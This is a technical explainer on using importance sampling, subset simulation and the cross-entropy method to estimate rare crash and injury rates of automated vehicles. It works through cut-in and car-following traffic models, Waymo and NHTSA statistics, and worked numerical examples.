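# Importance Sampling and Subset Simulation for Rare Failures in Automated Driving Tests

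## What is being estimated, and why ordinary testing is too slow

Importance sampling and subset simulation are statistical methods for estimating the probability of rare events. *Rare Event Simulation* (Beck and Zuev, 2015) presents both as tools for problems such as estimating the chance that a building fails in a future earthquake. In automated driving, the rare event is usually a crash. Ding Zhao, Lam and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios*, believed they were the first to use importance sampling to build test scenarios for automated vehicles.

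Vehicle makers can test automated driving by putting instrumented cars on public roads, but this is slow and expensive. They can also run a fixed list of track tests, such as the emergency-braking tests of the European New Car Assessment Programme, but a maker can tune a car to a fixed list, and nobody quite knows how the chosen cases relate to real traffic. A third method is to run the driving software many times in simulated traffic. Importance sampling and subset simulation speed up this method.

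### What a simulated test consists of

The system under test is the automated driving function, or a model of one, that controls a single car, called the tested car here. The simulator surrounds the tested car with other traffic, and a list of numbers fixes what that traffic does. In a cut-in, another vehicle changes lane and ends up in front of the tested car. Ding Zhao and colleagues describe a cut-in with three numbers, all taken when the other vehicle's centre line crosses the lane marking: its speed, the gap between its rear edge and the front of the tested car, and the time to collision, which is that gap divided by the closing speed. If the gap is 20 metres and the other vehicle is travelling 5 metres per second slower, the time to collision is 4 seconds. These three numbers also determine the tested car's speed. The other vehicle then holds its speed, and the simulation runs until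 the tested car has either braked in time or hit it.

A rule decides which outcomes count as failure. In *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025) call the component that applies this rule an oracle. It takes the whole sequence of positions and speeds and returns pass or fail. The rule might count any collision as a failure, or it might also count near misses below some distance. Near misses are far more common than crashes, so an estimate of how often one occurs can't be used for the other.

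Here x is the list of traffic numbers and I(x) is the verdict, 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass. The traffic model is a probability distribution for x that researchers fit to recordings of ordinary drivers. The goal is to estimate γ, the probability that a test drawn from this model ends in failure, which equals the average of I(x) over such tests.

This γ applies only to cut-ins. Multiplying it by the number of cut-ins per mile gives the rate of cut-in crashes per mile. The overall crash rate is the sum of such rates over every kind of encounter, but most published studies cover only one or two kinds.

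### Finding failures and estimating their rate

*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) separates three tasks that people often conflate as "testing". Falsification looks for any x that makes the system fail. Most-likely-failure analysis looks for the failing x with the highest probability under the traffic model. Failure probability estimation computes γ. The first two find failures that an engineer can fix. Corso and colleagues link the third to acceptance and certification.

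Searching for failures does not give a failure rate. Searches tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024), and *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) makes a similar criticism. Even a search that found hundreds of failures would not show how often each one occurs in real traffic.

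*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Xingyu Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) uses the example of a study of large IBM systems, which found that over 60% of the software faults were "5,000-year bugs", each causing a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation. Fixing many of these would barely change the product's safety, while fixing a few five-year bugs would change it a lot.

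They also show that directed testing does not always win even at finding defects. Suppose a team sorts driving into 100 kinds of scenario and gives each kind the same number of tests, and suppose the only defect lies in a kind that makes up 20% of real driving. Tests drawn at random from traffic then land in that kind 20 times as often as the team's evenly spread tests do. If the kind makes up 0.01% of driving, the advantage reverses, and the evenly spread tests land there 100 times as often. (Both figures assume that, once inside the right kind of scenario, the two approaches are equally likely to hit the defect.)

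The two aims also call for different treatment of crashes that no driver could avoid. Li and colleagues complain that many methods for generating critical tests put the vehicle in situations beyond its physical limits, such as another car cutting across at the last instant, and then reject the vehicle unfairly. Such a crash is a false alarm in a search for defects, but an estimate of the crash rate should include it, provided such situations are counted only as often as real drivers cause them. Importance sampling and subset simulation serve the second aim, though both also produce many failures.

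### How many tests ordinary Monte Carlo needs

Ordinary Monte Carlo draws n tests directly from the traffic model, runs them all, and takes the share that fail as its estimate of γ. Each verdict I(x) behaves like the toss of a very biased coin and has variance γ(1−γ). The average of n independent verdicts therefore has variance γ(1−γ)/n. For large n the average is close to normally distributed, so a confidence interval reaches this far on either side of the estimate:

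z √(γ(1−γ)/n)

Here z depends on the confidence level. It is 1.28 for 80% confidence and 1.96 for 95%.

A half-width of 0.001 would be excellent if γ were 0.1 and worthless if γ were 0.00005. Researchers in this field therefore divide the half-width by γ and work with the relative half-width, which they require to be no larger than some β:

z √((1−γ)/(γn)) ≤ β

Squaring both sides and solving for n gives the number of tests:

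n ≥ (z²/β²) · (1−γ)/γ

With 80% confidence and β = 0.2, z²/β² is 1.64/0.04, or about 41. For a rare failure, 1−γ is close to 1, so n is about 41/γ. The tester therefore needs to see about 41 failures however rare they are, and rarer failures take longer to collect. The number rises to 96 at 95% confidence, and halving β quadruples the number needed at either confidence level.

Because γ is unknown, testers cannot set n exactly in advance. They usually keep testing until the relative half-width, computed from the estimate so far, drops below β. This rule limits only sampling error, which Xingyu Zhao and colleagues distinguish from the simulator's own bias. Running more tests does not reduce that bias.

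Beck and Zuev stress a great strength of ordinary Monte Carlo, which is that its accuracy depends only on γ and n. For a given γ and target accuracy, a test with three traffic parameters needs the same n as a test with three thousand, whatever the shape of the failing region. Faster methods generally give up some of this robustness.

A stripped-down cut-in makes the cost concrete. Let a single number X stand for how dangerous the cut-in is, with larger values meaning more danger. X follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so mild cut-ins are common and severe ones become steadily rarer. The system under test copes with everything up to X = 10 and crashes whenever X exceeds 10. (The exponential shape is not arbitrary: Ding Zhao and colleagues use it for the reciprocal of time to collision, which also grows with danger.) The failure probability is then

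γ = P(X > 10) = e⁻¹⁰ = 4.54 in 100,000

or about one crash in 22,000 cut-ins. The formula calls for about 904,000 tests. At ten seconds of computing per test, that would keep one processor busy for about 105 days, for one version of the software and one kind of encounter.

Stopping early gives poor estimates. A tester who ran 10,000 of these cut-ins would see no crashes about 64% of the time, and would then estimate γ as zero. With exactly one crash, the estimate would be 10 in 100,000, more than double the true value. Because the exact value takes one line to compute, the example is also a convenient check on any method meant to be faster.

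### What real miles can and cannot measure

The same arithmetic holds for road testing, with miles in place of tests. Kalra and Paddock's 2016 RAND report, *Driving to Safety*, applied it to the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Estimating a rate that low to within 20%, with 95% confidence, would take 8.8 billion miles of driving, or about 400 years for a hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles per hour. Estimating the rates of reported injuries and reported crashes to the same precision and confidence would take 125 million and 51 million miles. At the time, Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo's, had driven about 1.3 million miles.

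Crashes are about as rare now as they were in 2013, when Americans drove 0.53 million miles for each police-reported crash and 99 million for each fatal one, according to Ding Zhao and colleagues. The latest full-year counts, in *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) from NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, are 6.18 million police-reported crashes and 36,297 fatal ones over 3.29 trillion miles. That works out to 0.53 million miles per police-reported crash and 91 million per fatal crash. For 2025, NHTSA has so far published only a projection of 36,640 deaths, in *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026).

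These figures divide crashes by the miles driven by all vehicles. Because a crash often involves more than one vehicle, miles per crashed vehicle is a better number for comparison with a single fleet. The US National Safety Council (NSC) lists 55,620 vehicles in fatal crashes in 2024 and 10.9 million in all police-reported crashes. On average, a vehicle therefore travels about 59 million miles between fatal crashes and 300,000 miles between police-reported ones.

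Driverless mileage has grown greatly since 2016. Waymo reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, all in five US urban areas, and compares its crashes with those of human drivers in the same places. The crash counts in the last column are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Outcome | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Waymo crashes behind the rate |
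|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | about 183 |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | about 80 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | about 3 |

The first two rows have well over the required 41 events, so mileage alone is now enough to estimate those rates well. For injury crashes, the relative half-width at 80% confidence is about 9%. The third row has only three crashes, where human drivers would have had 58. That is very strong evidence of an improvement, but the rate is still uncertain, because a 95% interval around three events runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, a fourteenfold range.

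Waymo gives no separate result for fatal crashes because it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant one. At the average American rate, its mileage would have produced four or five fatal crashes. Collecting 41 would take about 2.4 billion miles at that rate, and about 24 billion if the vehicles were ten times safer.

Breaking the totals down by crash type also leaves much less data for each type. Of the injury crash types Waymo lists, only front-to-rear collisions between vehicles had more than 41 crashes, with 88. There were 15 at intersections, 7 with pedestrians and 2 involving a single vehicle. The analysis excludes freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles, and the cities it serves get no appreciable snow.

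Waymo also uses simulation as evidence about fatal crashes. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver in each with Waymo's software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. These results are useful evidence about crashes that humans cause, but they cannot reveal crashes that only an automated vehicle would cause, and they do not provide a rate of fatal crashes.

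Road miles are direct evidence only about the software that drove them, however many there are. Waymo pools the records of all its releases because splitting them would leave too few crashes for each, and it judges each new release by a separate safety process before deployment. Xingyu Zhao and colleagues point out that the usual statistics assume a constant failure rate, which a software update can change. A release that has not yet driven has no road record, and building one means exposing the public to it.

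A simulator can test that release before it drives a mile, but ordinary Monte Carlo needs 41/γ tests for every kind of encounter. Importance sampling reduces that number by drawing tests from an altered distribution in which failures are common, then weighting each result to correct for the change. Subset simulation uses a series of increasingly dangerous sets of tests, and estimates the failure probability by multiplying the much larger probabilities of moving from each set to the next.

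## Turning driving records and crash data into a model of traffic

Importance sampling and subset simulation both start from a traffic model. To build one, researchers usually choose a scenario, find every instance of it in recorded driving, describe each instance with a few numbers, fit probability distributions to those numbers, and then work out how the numbers depend on one another.

### Choosing the scenario

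Crash records usually guide the first step. According to Ding Zhao's thesis, *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles* (2016), the US Department of Transportation's Volpe research centre merged General Motors' list of 44 crash types with the department's own list of situations that come just before a crash, producing 37 pre-crash scenarios. Volpe later used police reports, crash investigations and in-car event recorders to pick five priority groups of crashes between vehicles: car-following, lane change, left turn, crossing paths and opposite directions.

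Zhao modelled the first two. Lane changes alone account for 240,000 to 610,000 reported crashes and about 60,000 injuries a year in the US.

### Extracting events from the recordings

The driving data came from the Safety Pilot Model Deployment, a US trial of vehicles that exchange safety messages by radio. By April 2015 its 2,842 vehicles had logged 34.9 million miles in and around Ann Arbor, Michigan. Only 98 of them, all sedans, carried a Mobileye camera that measures the distance to other vehicles and the position of the lane markings, so the traffic models use data from about 1.3 million miles. The camera's distance error is about 5% at 45 metres and 10% at 90 metres.

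Ding Zhao and colleagues took cut-ins from these recordings. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2016), in *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles in Car-Following Maneuvers*, took stretches of car-following, in which one car stays behind another in the same lane. Both teams used simple rules:

| | Cut-ins | Car-following |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between the vehicles | 0.1 to 75 m | 0.1 to 90 m |
| Speed of each vehicle | 2 to 40 m/s | no rule |
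| Area | no rule | 82.0° to 88.2° west, 41.0° to 44.5° north |
| Lane changes | the event itself | none by either vehicle, and nobody cutting in between |
| Duration | one instant, as the other car's centre line crosses the marking | more than 50 s |
| Events found | 403,581 | 163,332 |

Earlier studies of lane changes mostly had a few hundred events, so these samples are large. The selection rules still affect what they contain. For instance, if a driver avoided a braking car by swerving into the next lane, the rule against lane changes removes that stretch of car-following from the data.

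In most of the 403,581 cut-ins, the other vehicle was pulling away, so there was no immediate danger. Ding Zhao and colleagues kept only the cut-ins in which the gap was shrinking, about 173,600 of them. The paper gives both 173,692 and 173,592. That is one closing cut-in every 7.64 miles, so a car that crashed in one of every 22,000 closing cut-ins, like the one in the simplified example above, would crash this way about once every 168,000 miles.

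### Fitting the cut-in model

Ding Zhao and colleagues described a cut-in with three numbers: the other vehicle's speed, the gap, and the time to collision. They used the recorded distribution of speeds directly, with its one peak for local roads and another for highways. For the gap and the time to collision, they fitted curves to the reciprocals.

Dangerous cut-ins have short times to collision, so their values are squeezed together near zero. Harmless ones spread over a huge range, because time to collision goes to infinity as the closing speed goes to zero. Taking reciprocals reverses this. A time to collision of 10 seconds becomes 0.1, 1 second becomes 1, and half a second becomes 2. Harmless events then cluster near zero and dangerous ones spread out along the tail, which is the shape that standard distributions for rare large values describe.

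For the reciprocal of the gap, a software package tried 17 families of distribution and scored them with the Bayesian information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters. Ding Zhao and colleagues used a Pareto distribution, with density

f(x) = (1/σ) · (1 + k(x − θ)/σ)^(−1−1/k)

Here θ is the smallest possible value, σ sets the scale, and k sets how slowly the tail falls. A Pareto tail falls as a power of x, so it gives extreme events a much higher probability than an exponential tail does. The extraction rules limit the distribution to gaps between 0.1 and 75 metres.

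For the reciprocal of time to collision they used an exponential distribution:

f(x) = (1/λ) · e^(−x/λ)

The mean λ falls as the other vehicle's speed rises, so cut-ins on fast roads tend to leave more time. Ding Zhao and colleagues calculated λ for each of several speed ranges and interpolated linearly between the results to cover every speed.

A Pareto distribution fit the data almost as well as the exponential. Their scores differed by only 0.23%, and the team chose the exponential because it is simpler. But the score mostly reflects the bulk of the data, and two distributions that agree there can give very different probabilities in the tail, where the crashes are.

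The last step is dependence. The team found that speed had little effect on the gap, and that the gap had little effect on the time to collision. Only the link between speed and time to collision mattered. Writing v for speed, r for the reciprocal of the gap and t for the reciprocal of time to collision, the whole model is then

f(v, r, t) = f(v) · f(r) · f(t | v)

To generate a cut-in, a computer draws v from the recorded speeds, r from the Pareto distribution, and t from the exponential distribution with the mean for that v. These three values determine the tested car's speed. For example, if v = 20 metres per second, r = 0.05 and t = 0.25, the gap is 20 metres and the time to collision is 4 seconds. The closing speed is then 20/4 = 5 metres per second, so the tested car is travelling at 20 + 5 = 25 metres per second.

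The model treats gap and time to collision as independent, which can't be exactly right. Both vehicles had to be travelling at between 2 and 40 metres per second to enter the data, so no recorded closing speed exceeds 38 metres per second. Yet independent draws can pair a 60-metre gap with a time to collision of 1 second, which implies a closing speed of 60 metres per second. Such pairs are presumably rare, but they fall in the dangerous part of the distribution, so anyone reusing the model should check how many of its simulated crashes start from closing speeds above 38 metres per second.

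### A lead vehicle that keeps changing speed

Three numbers drawn once are enough for a cut-in because the other vehicle then holds its speed. In car-following the danger comes from what the lead vehicle does over many seconds, so Zhao, Huang and colleagues needed a rule that produces its acceleration step by step. The steps are 0.3 seconds long, and the rule is

a(next) = 0.03395 + 0.8516 · a(now) − 0.001406 · v(now) + u

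Acceleration a is in metres per second squared and speed v is in metres per second. The term u is random noise, drawn at each step from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 0.3949.

The coefficients mean that about 85% of the present acceleration carries over to the next step, so without noise, braking halves in about 1.3 seconds. The speed term pulls the car gently towards 24 metres per second (54 miles per hour), where it cancels the constant. A lead car braking at 2 metres per second squared while travelling at 20 metres per second will on average be braking at 1.7 one step later, give or take 0.4.

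The rule depends only on the present step. A real driver who brakes for a red light keeps braking until the car stops, but in this model braking fades on average. A long, hard stop can occur only if the noise happens to add braking many steps in a row.

Hard braking is therefore very unlikely under this model. Ignoring the tiny speed term, the fitted model gives acceleration a long-run standard deviation of about 0.75 metres per second squared. Braking at 6 metres per second squared, an ordinary emergency stop on a dry road, is eight standard deviations from the mean. Under a normal distribution, its probability at any one step is below one in a quadrillion.

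Zhao, Huang and colleagues made two fitting choices that are sensible for describing typical driving but understate hard braking. They calculated the lead car's acceleration from changes in its speed, then smoothed it with a moving average over 16 readings, or 1.6 seconds at the camera's ten readings per second, which makes brief, sharp braking look weaker than it was. They also estimated the coefficients with a method that gives less weight to outliers, which in these data include hard stops.

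### Modelling the whole path of a cut-in

In *Efficient Injury Risk Assessment for Automated Driving Systems Using Subset Simulation*, Gyllenhammar, Åsljung and colleagues (2025) describe a cut-in in much more detail, using 15 numbers. For each of 12,443 recorded cut-ins, they fitted two fifth-degree polynomials, one for the other vehicle's movement along the road and one for its movement across it. Each polynomial has six coefficients, which gives 12 of the numbers. The other three are the duration of the event, the tested car's initial position in its lane and its initial speed.

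The team used a Gaussian mixture, which describes the data as several overlapping clouds. Each cloud is a normal distribution in all 15 dimensions, with its own centre, weight, and covariance matrix, which describes how the numbers vary together. Fitting a separate curve to each number would lose the links between them, and the coefficients of a polynomial mean little on their own. The team modelled cut-ins from the left and from the right separately, and used six clouds for each because the Bayesian information criterion improved little beyond six.

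This avoids assumptions such as the independence of gap and time to collision, but it needs far more parameters. If every cloud has a full covariance matrix, each has 135 parameters besides its weight, and the two mixtures together have about 1,630. That is fewer than eight recorded cut-ins per parameter, whereas the Ann Arbor model had a handful of parameters fitted to 173,600 events.

The mixture also produces some events that aren't cut-ins, because it doesn't require the other vehicle to start in the neighbouring lane. In the simulations, some of the most severe collisions involved a vehicle that started almost directly in front of the tested car. Gyllenhammar and colleagues call this a loophole. They keep these events, which therefore contribute to the estimated risk.

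Their published results also cover only the cloud with the highest failure rate. Its collision frequency was ten times the next highest, so they expect it to account for most of the total. To get a rate for all cut-ins, one would still have to weight each cloud's rate by its share of cut-ins and add the results.

### Newer data sets and methods

Other recent work does not assume a named distribution. *Comparing Normalizing Flows with Kernel Density Estimation in Estimating Risk* (2025) uses 2,916 cut-ins from highD, a set of drone recordings of German motorways, and describes each with four numbers. Kernel density estimation places a small bump of probability on every recorded event and adds the bumps up. A normalizing flow is a neural network that learns how to stretch and bend a simple distribution until it matches the data. The study uses both methods to estimate the collision risk of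 the same driver model, starting with 292 of the cut-ins and then adding more. This is useful because most teams have data sets closer in size to those 292 cut-ins than to Ann Arbor's data.

Scenario extraction is also becoming more automatic. *Processing and Analyzing Real-World Driving Data* (2025) presents an algorithm that cuts whole recorded trips into scenarios of different types by finding the peaks and troughs in a car's speed and applying thresholds, such as a drop of more than 5 metres per second. This could replace separate hand-written rules for every scenario, though the thresholds still determine which events count.

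The largest new source is the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, with 104,000 clips from several US metropolitan areas, each 9.1 seconds long and sampled ten times a second. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) searches 25,906 of them for cut-ins and compares the gaps that people accept in front of Waymo's own car with those they accept in front of human drivers.

Zhao's thesis assumes that people treat an automated car like any other, partly because some makers hide the sensors. If people actually cut in closer to a car they recognise as automated, a model fitted to human drivers in Ann Arbor would understate the danger.

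Short clips show how closely people cut in, but they give a rate per mile only if we know how the clips were chosen from the full recordings.

Some researchers use driving records to choose tests without estimating any probability. Yin, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Test Concrete Scenarios Extraction of Lane-Changing Scenarios*, combined a Chinese naturalistic driving data set with expert knowledge of three dangerous kinds of lane change. From 9,000 specific scenarios, they selected 701 high-risk and 446 medium-risk ones for field tests. Scores on those tests can rank cars against each other but don't give their crash rates.

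### Crash data as a benchmark

Crash databases show which scenarios matter and how often human drivers crash, which provides a benchmark for an automated car's estimated crash rate. Before Zhao turned to importance sampling, he went further and used the human crash rate to link his simulations to real roads.

That earlier method also modeled car-following, but it used different data. In the Integrated Vehicle-Based Safety Systems trial, 108 drivers in three age groups each drove an instrumented car for about six weeks, covering 213,000 miles in all. Zhao took 1.5 million readings of the car's acceleration and its acceleration 0.3 seconds later, sorted them into speed bands one mile per hour wide, and fitted a Gaussian mixture with four components to each band. This gave him a model of a lead vehicle that behaved like the recorded drivers.

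Zhao also needed a model of a human driver following behind. Most car-following models describe attentive driving, and one well-known model guarantees that no crash happens, so they are no use for counting crashes. Zhao used a model from the University of Michigan in which the driver judges closing speed only coarsely, reacts late, and is sometimes distracted. In the milder kind of distraction, the driver still watches the road but drives worse, while in the other, the driver looks away and stops reacting to the car ahead.

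To get more crashes, Zhao removed the most common 99.5% of the lead vehicle's behaviour, leaving only unusual accelerations. The simulated human driver then crashed every 6.98 miles. In the national statistics for 2013, Americans drove 817,000 miles for each police-reported rear-end crash. Zhao halved that distance because roughly half of crashes are not reported to the police, divided it by 6.98, and concluded that the altered traffic produced crashes about 58,500 times as often as real traffic.

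The figure compares a simulated human's crashes with real ones, so it is only as good as the simulation of the human. It also can't be applied to an automated car, because the crash rate of a system that brakes well in routine traffic but badly in extreme cases would rise by a different factor from a distracted human's. Zhao acknowledges in his thesis that the method can rank two designs but may not give an accurate crash rate for either. This limit led him to importance sampling, which gets its correction from the traffic model itself and doesn't need a national crash rate.

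### From impact speed to injury

Crash records also supply injury-risk curves, which give the probability that someone is hurt at a given impact speed. Injury severity is usually measured on the Maximum Abbreviated Injury Scale (MAIS), which grades a person by their worst injury. MAIS2+ means moderate or worse, MAIS3+ serious or worse, and MAIS5+ critical or worse.

For both Ann Arbor models Zhao used a curve from Kusano and Gabler for MAIS2+ injuries to people in the tested car:

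P = 1 / (1 + e^(6.691 − 0.1·Δv))

The curve gives a 2% chance of such an injury at a Δv of 30 km/h, 16% at 50 km/h, and 50% at 67 km/h. To estimate an injury rate, one replaces I(x) with P, so a mild crash adds a little to the total and a severe one adds nearly 1.

Zhao defined Δv as the closing speed at the moment of impact. In crash research, Δv normally means the change in one vehicle's own speed during the collision, which is half the closing speed when two cars of equal weight lock together. Using the closing speed in an injury curve fitted to the change in speed therefore badly overstates injuries. For a closing speed of 50 kilometres per hour between two such cars, Kusano and Gabler's curve gives an injury probability of 16% if Δv is the closing speed and 1.5% if it is the change in speed.

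Gyllenhammar and colleagues took their curves for MAIS3+ and MAIS5+ from a 2021 study by McMurry, Cormier and colleagues, which covers impacts from any direction. The MAIS5+ curve reaches 40% at about 94 kilometres per hour. Gyllenhammar and colleagues note that using closing speed overstates the severity of collisions, while treating every collision as straight-on understates it, because the curves are lowest at that angle. They also question how reliable the curves are where the probability is close to zero or one. Low-speed collisions are so common that even small errors near zero can add up.

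### What crash databases leave out

Crash databases count lane changes that end in crashes, but estimating γ also requires data on the safe ones, which go unreported. Even a complete record of the country's lane-change crashes could not show how many closing cut-ins a driver meets per mile or how the gaps are distributed. Researchers call this missing quantity exposure, and it has to come from naturalistic driving data.

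Even 1.3 million miles of recorded driving contain very few serious emergencies, so a traffic model has to extrapolate from milder events to cover the most dangerous ones. According to Zhao's thesis, data sets of this size do not solve the problem of modelling how people behave in emergencies.

Crash databases also describe human failures. Zhao's thesis divides dangerous situations into those hard only for people, such as driving while drowsy, those hard only for automated cars, such as a software bug, and those hard for both, such as an aggressive cut-in. Crash records show the first and third kinds. They contain almost nothing about the second, such as a camera misreading a pedestrian's hand gesture, and they may give the wrong weight to situations that are hard for both but for different reasons.

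The traffic models above don't fill this gap. Zhao assumed that the tested car's sensors and controls work perfectly, so his crash rates cover only danger from other drivers. Gyllenhammar and colleagues limit the tested car's view to 30 metres, as a faulty perception system might. They estimate the risk given that fault, but the probability of the fault would have to come from another source.

### When there are no data

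Some scenarios have too few recordings to fit a model. For these, Sharp (2020) combines data with expert judgement in *Reliability Assessment of Complex Vehicle Scenarios with Subset Simulation*, a master's thesis at the Technical University of Munich. One of its scenarios is a highway cut-out from the Euro NCAP programme, in which the car ahead leaves the lane and reveals another vehicle in front of it. Sharp described the scenario with a set of parameters and gave each one a distribution, fitted to driving data where they existed and chosen from expert assumptions or other sources where they didn't.

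A Bayesian network then gives the joint distribution of the parameters. It is a diagram in which arrows run from each parameter to the ones it influences, and the probability of a complete scenario is the product of each parameter's probability given the parameters that point to it. The Ann Arbor cut-in model is a very small Bayesian network, with a single arrow from speed to time-to-collision. A network suits Sharp's purpose because each parameter's probability can come from a different source. An expert who can't specify a joint distribution for a dozen quantities may still be able to say how speed affects the distance that drivers keep.

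Sharp ran subset simulation on the resulting model and compared the failing tests with ordinary ones to see which parameters most influenced failure. Those parameters are worth more data, so a first estimate based partly on guesses can guide the next round of collection. This comparison relies on the assumed model, so it can miss parameters that matter. If the experts set a parameter's range too narrow, the dangerous values never occur in the simulation, and the parameter can look unimportant. Sharp names the quality of the assumptions as the main limit on the results.

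## Importance sampling for a lane change

Ding Zhao and colleagues used importance sampling in 2016 to estimate how often cut-ins would lead an automated car into conflicts, crashes and injuries. The formula they used is general, and *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) still uses it to estimate crash rates.

### The weighted average

The proposal distribution, or proposal, is the altered distribution from which importance sampling draws its tests. Call its density g(x), and the density of the traffic model f(x). The likelihood ratio of a test is

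L(x) = f(x) / g(x)

If the proposal produces some cut-in 1,000 times as often as traffic does, the likelihood ratio is 0.001, and a crash in that cut-in counts as a thousandth of a crash. The tester draws n tests from g, runs them all, and computes

estimate of γ = (1/n) · [I(x₁)L(x₁) + I(x₂)L(x₂) + … + I(xₙ)L(xₙ)]

A test that passes still contributes zero. The estimate is unbiased, which means that its average over many repetitions equals γ. To see why, take the expected value of a single term when x comes from g:

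∫ I(x) · [f(x)/g(x)] · g(x) dx = ∫ I(x) f(x) dx = γ

The proposal cancels out for any number of tests, so the choice of proposal affects only how widely the estimates scatter around γ.

The proposal g must give some probability to every failing test that can occur in traffic, because a failure that g never produces can't enter the average. It may leave out safe tests, which contribute nothing. In the simplified cut-in from earlier, the danger X follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the car crashes whenever X exceeds 10. If a proposal draws X only between 10 and 12, every test crashes and the estimate settles quickly, but at about 86% of the true value. The other 14% of crashes have X above 12, and the test results would not show that they are missing.

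The number of tests follows from the variance, as it did for ordinary Monte Carlo. One term of the sum has variance E[I·L²] − γ², where E is the average over the proposal. Putting this in place of γ(1−γ) gives

n ≥ (z²/β²) · (E[I·L²]/γ² − 1)

If g is the same as f, every weight is 1 and the bracket becomes (1−γ)/γ, which is the ordinary formula again.

The fraction E[I·L²]/γ² equals the average weight of a crash divided by γ, where the average takes crashes in the proportions in which traffic produces them. In ordinary testing every crash has weight 1, so the fraction is 1/γ, or about 22,000 in the example. A good proposal lowers the weights of the most common crashes towards γ, which brings the fraction towards 1.

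### The simplified cut-in again

Suppose the proposal for X is also exponential, but with a larger mean m. The likelihood ratio is then

L(x) = m · e^(−x(1 − 1/m))

With m = 11, about 40% of the tests crash. A crash at X = 10 counts as about one 800th of a crash, a crash at X = 12 as one 5,000th, and a crash at X = 20 as one seven-millionth. The variance formula works out to

n ≥ 41 · (m·e^(10/m) / (2 − 1/m) − 1)

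which is 546 tests for m = 11, compared with 904,000 for ordinary Monte Carlo at the same precision. Other means give these results:

| Mean of the proposal | Share of tests that crash | Tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the traffic model) | 0.005% | 904,000 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 8,080 |
| 5 | 14% | 802 |
| 11 | 40% | 546 |
| 30 | 72% | 833 |
| 100 | 90% | 2,240 |

With any proposal mean from 5 to 30, fewer than 850 tests are enough. The last row shows that a proposal can produce many crashes and still be a poor choice. With a mean of 100, nine tests in ten crash, but most of the crashes have X above 50. Such cut-ins practically never happen in traffic, so their weights are close to zero, and the estimate depends on the few tests with X just above 10.

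A proposal with a mean of 0.5 or less satisfies the coverage condition, since every value of X remains possible. It is useless, however, because the variance of the estimator is infinite.

### The ideal proposal

The best possible proposal is the traffic model restricted to failures:

g*(x) = f(x)/γ if the test fails, and 0 if it passes

Every test drawn from g* fails and has the weight f(x)/g*(x) = γ, so the average is exactly γ after a single test and has zero variance.

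A tester cannot use this proposal directly, because writing down its density requires knowing γ, the unknown quantity, and knowing in advance which tests fail. A tester could draw from g* by running ordinary tests and keeping only the failures, but that is the slow process importance sampling is meant to avoid.

The distribution g* is still useful as a target. In the example, g* is an exponential distribution that starts at 10 instead of 0, so its mean is 11. A mean of 11 is therefore sensible for the proposal, because it makes the average danger in the tests match the average danger among real crashes.

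### The cross-entropy method

With a simulated car, the tester doesn't know where the crashes begin and has to find a good proposal by running tests. Zhao and colleagues did this with the cross-entropy method, which Reuven Rubinstein first proposed. It starts from a family of distributions that differ only in a parameter θ, and looks for the member closest to g*. The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

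D = ∫ g*(x) · ln[g*(x)/g_θ(x)] dx

Only the g_θ term of D depends on θ, so minimizing D is the same as maximizing the average of ln g_θ(x) over real crashes. This is an ordinary maximum-likelihood fit of the family to those crashes. Real crashes are too rare to collect, so the method samples crashes from an altered distribution and weights each one by its likelihood ratio.

The family comes from exponential tilting, which multiplies a density by e^(θx) and rescales it so that the total probability is 1. The reciprocal of time to collision was easy to handle because tilting an exponential distribution gives another exponential distribution with a different mean. The reciprocal of the gap was harder because it had a Pareto distribution. Since e^(θx) grows faster than a Pareto tail falls, the tilted density has an infinite total unless the tail is cut off. Zhao and colleagues therefore tilted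 the exponential distribution closest to their Pareto distribution.

For each of the two reciprocals, the search then runs as follows:

1. Choose a starting mean for the proposal.
2. Draw a batch of cut-ins and simulate them. Zhao and colleagues used 100 per round for conflicts and 500 for crashes, which are rarer.
3. For each cut-in that fails, compute its likelihood ratio against the original traffic model.
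4. Set the new mean to the weighted average of x over the failures, Σ L·I·x / Σ L·I.
5. Return to step 2 with the new mean.

For conflicts they took the values from the tenth round, fixed them, and ran the actual estimate with that proposal.

Step 4 is the closed-form update, and it needs no optimisation software. Suppose a round in the simplified example uses a proposal with mean 5, and three tests crash, at X = 10.5, 11 and 14. Their plain average is 11.8. Their likelihood ratios are about 0.00112, 0.00075 and 0.00007, so the crash at 14 has little effect on the weighted average, which is 10.8. The proposal for the next round uses this weighted average as its mean.

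The update estimates the same quantity, the average among real crashes, whatever the starting mean. Later rounds mainly reduce the noise in this estimate. A poor starting mean matters because it produces few crashes to average. About three of 500 tests end in a crash if the starting mean is 2, and about 68 do if it is 5.

If no test in a round fails, the update divides zero by zero, so Zhao's thesis requires at least one failure in every round. This rules out starting from the traffic model itself. The simulated car crashed in about 7 of every million closing cut-ins, so only about one in 300 sets of 500 cut-ins drawn from the traffic model would include a crash. In *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Using Piecewise Mixture Models*, Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2017) also recommend starting from a distribution that already favours the rare events.

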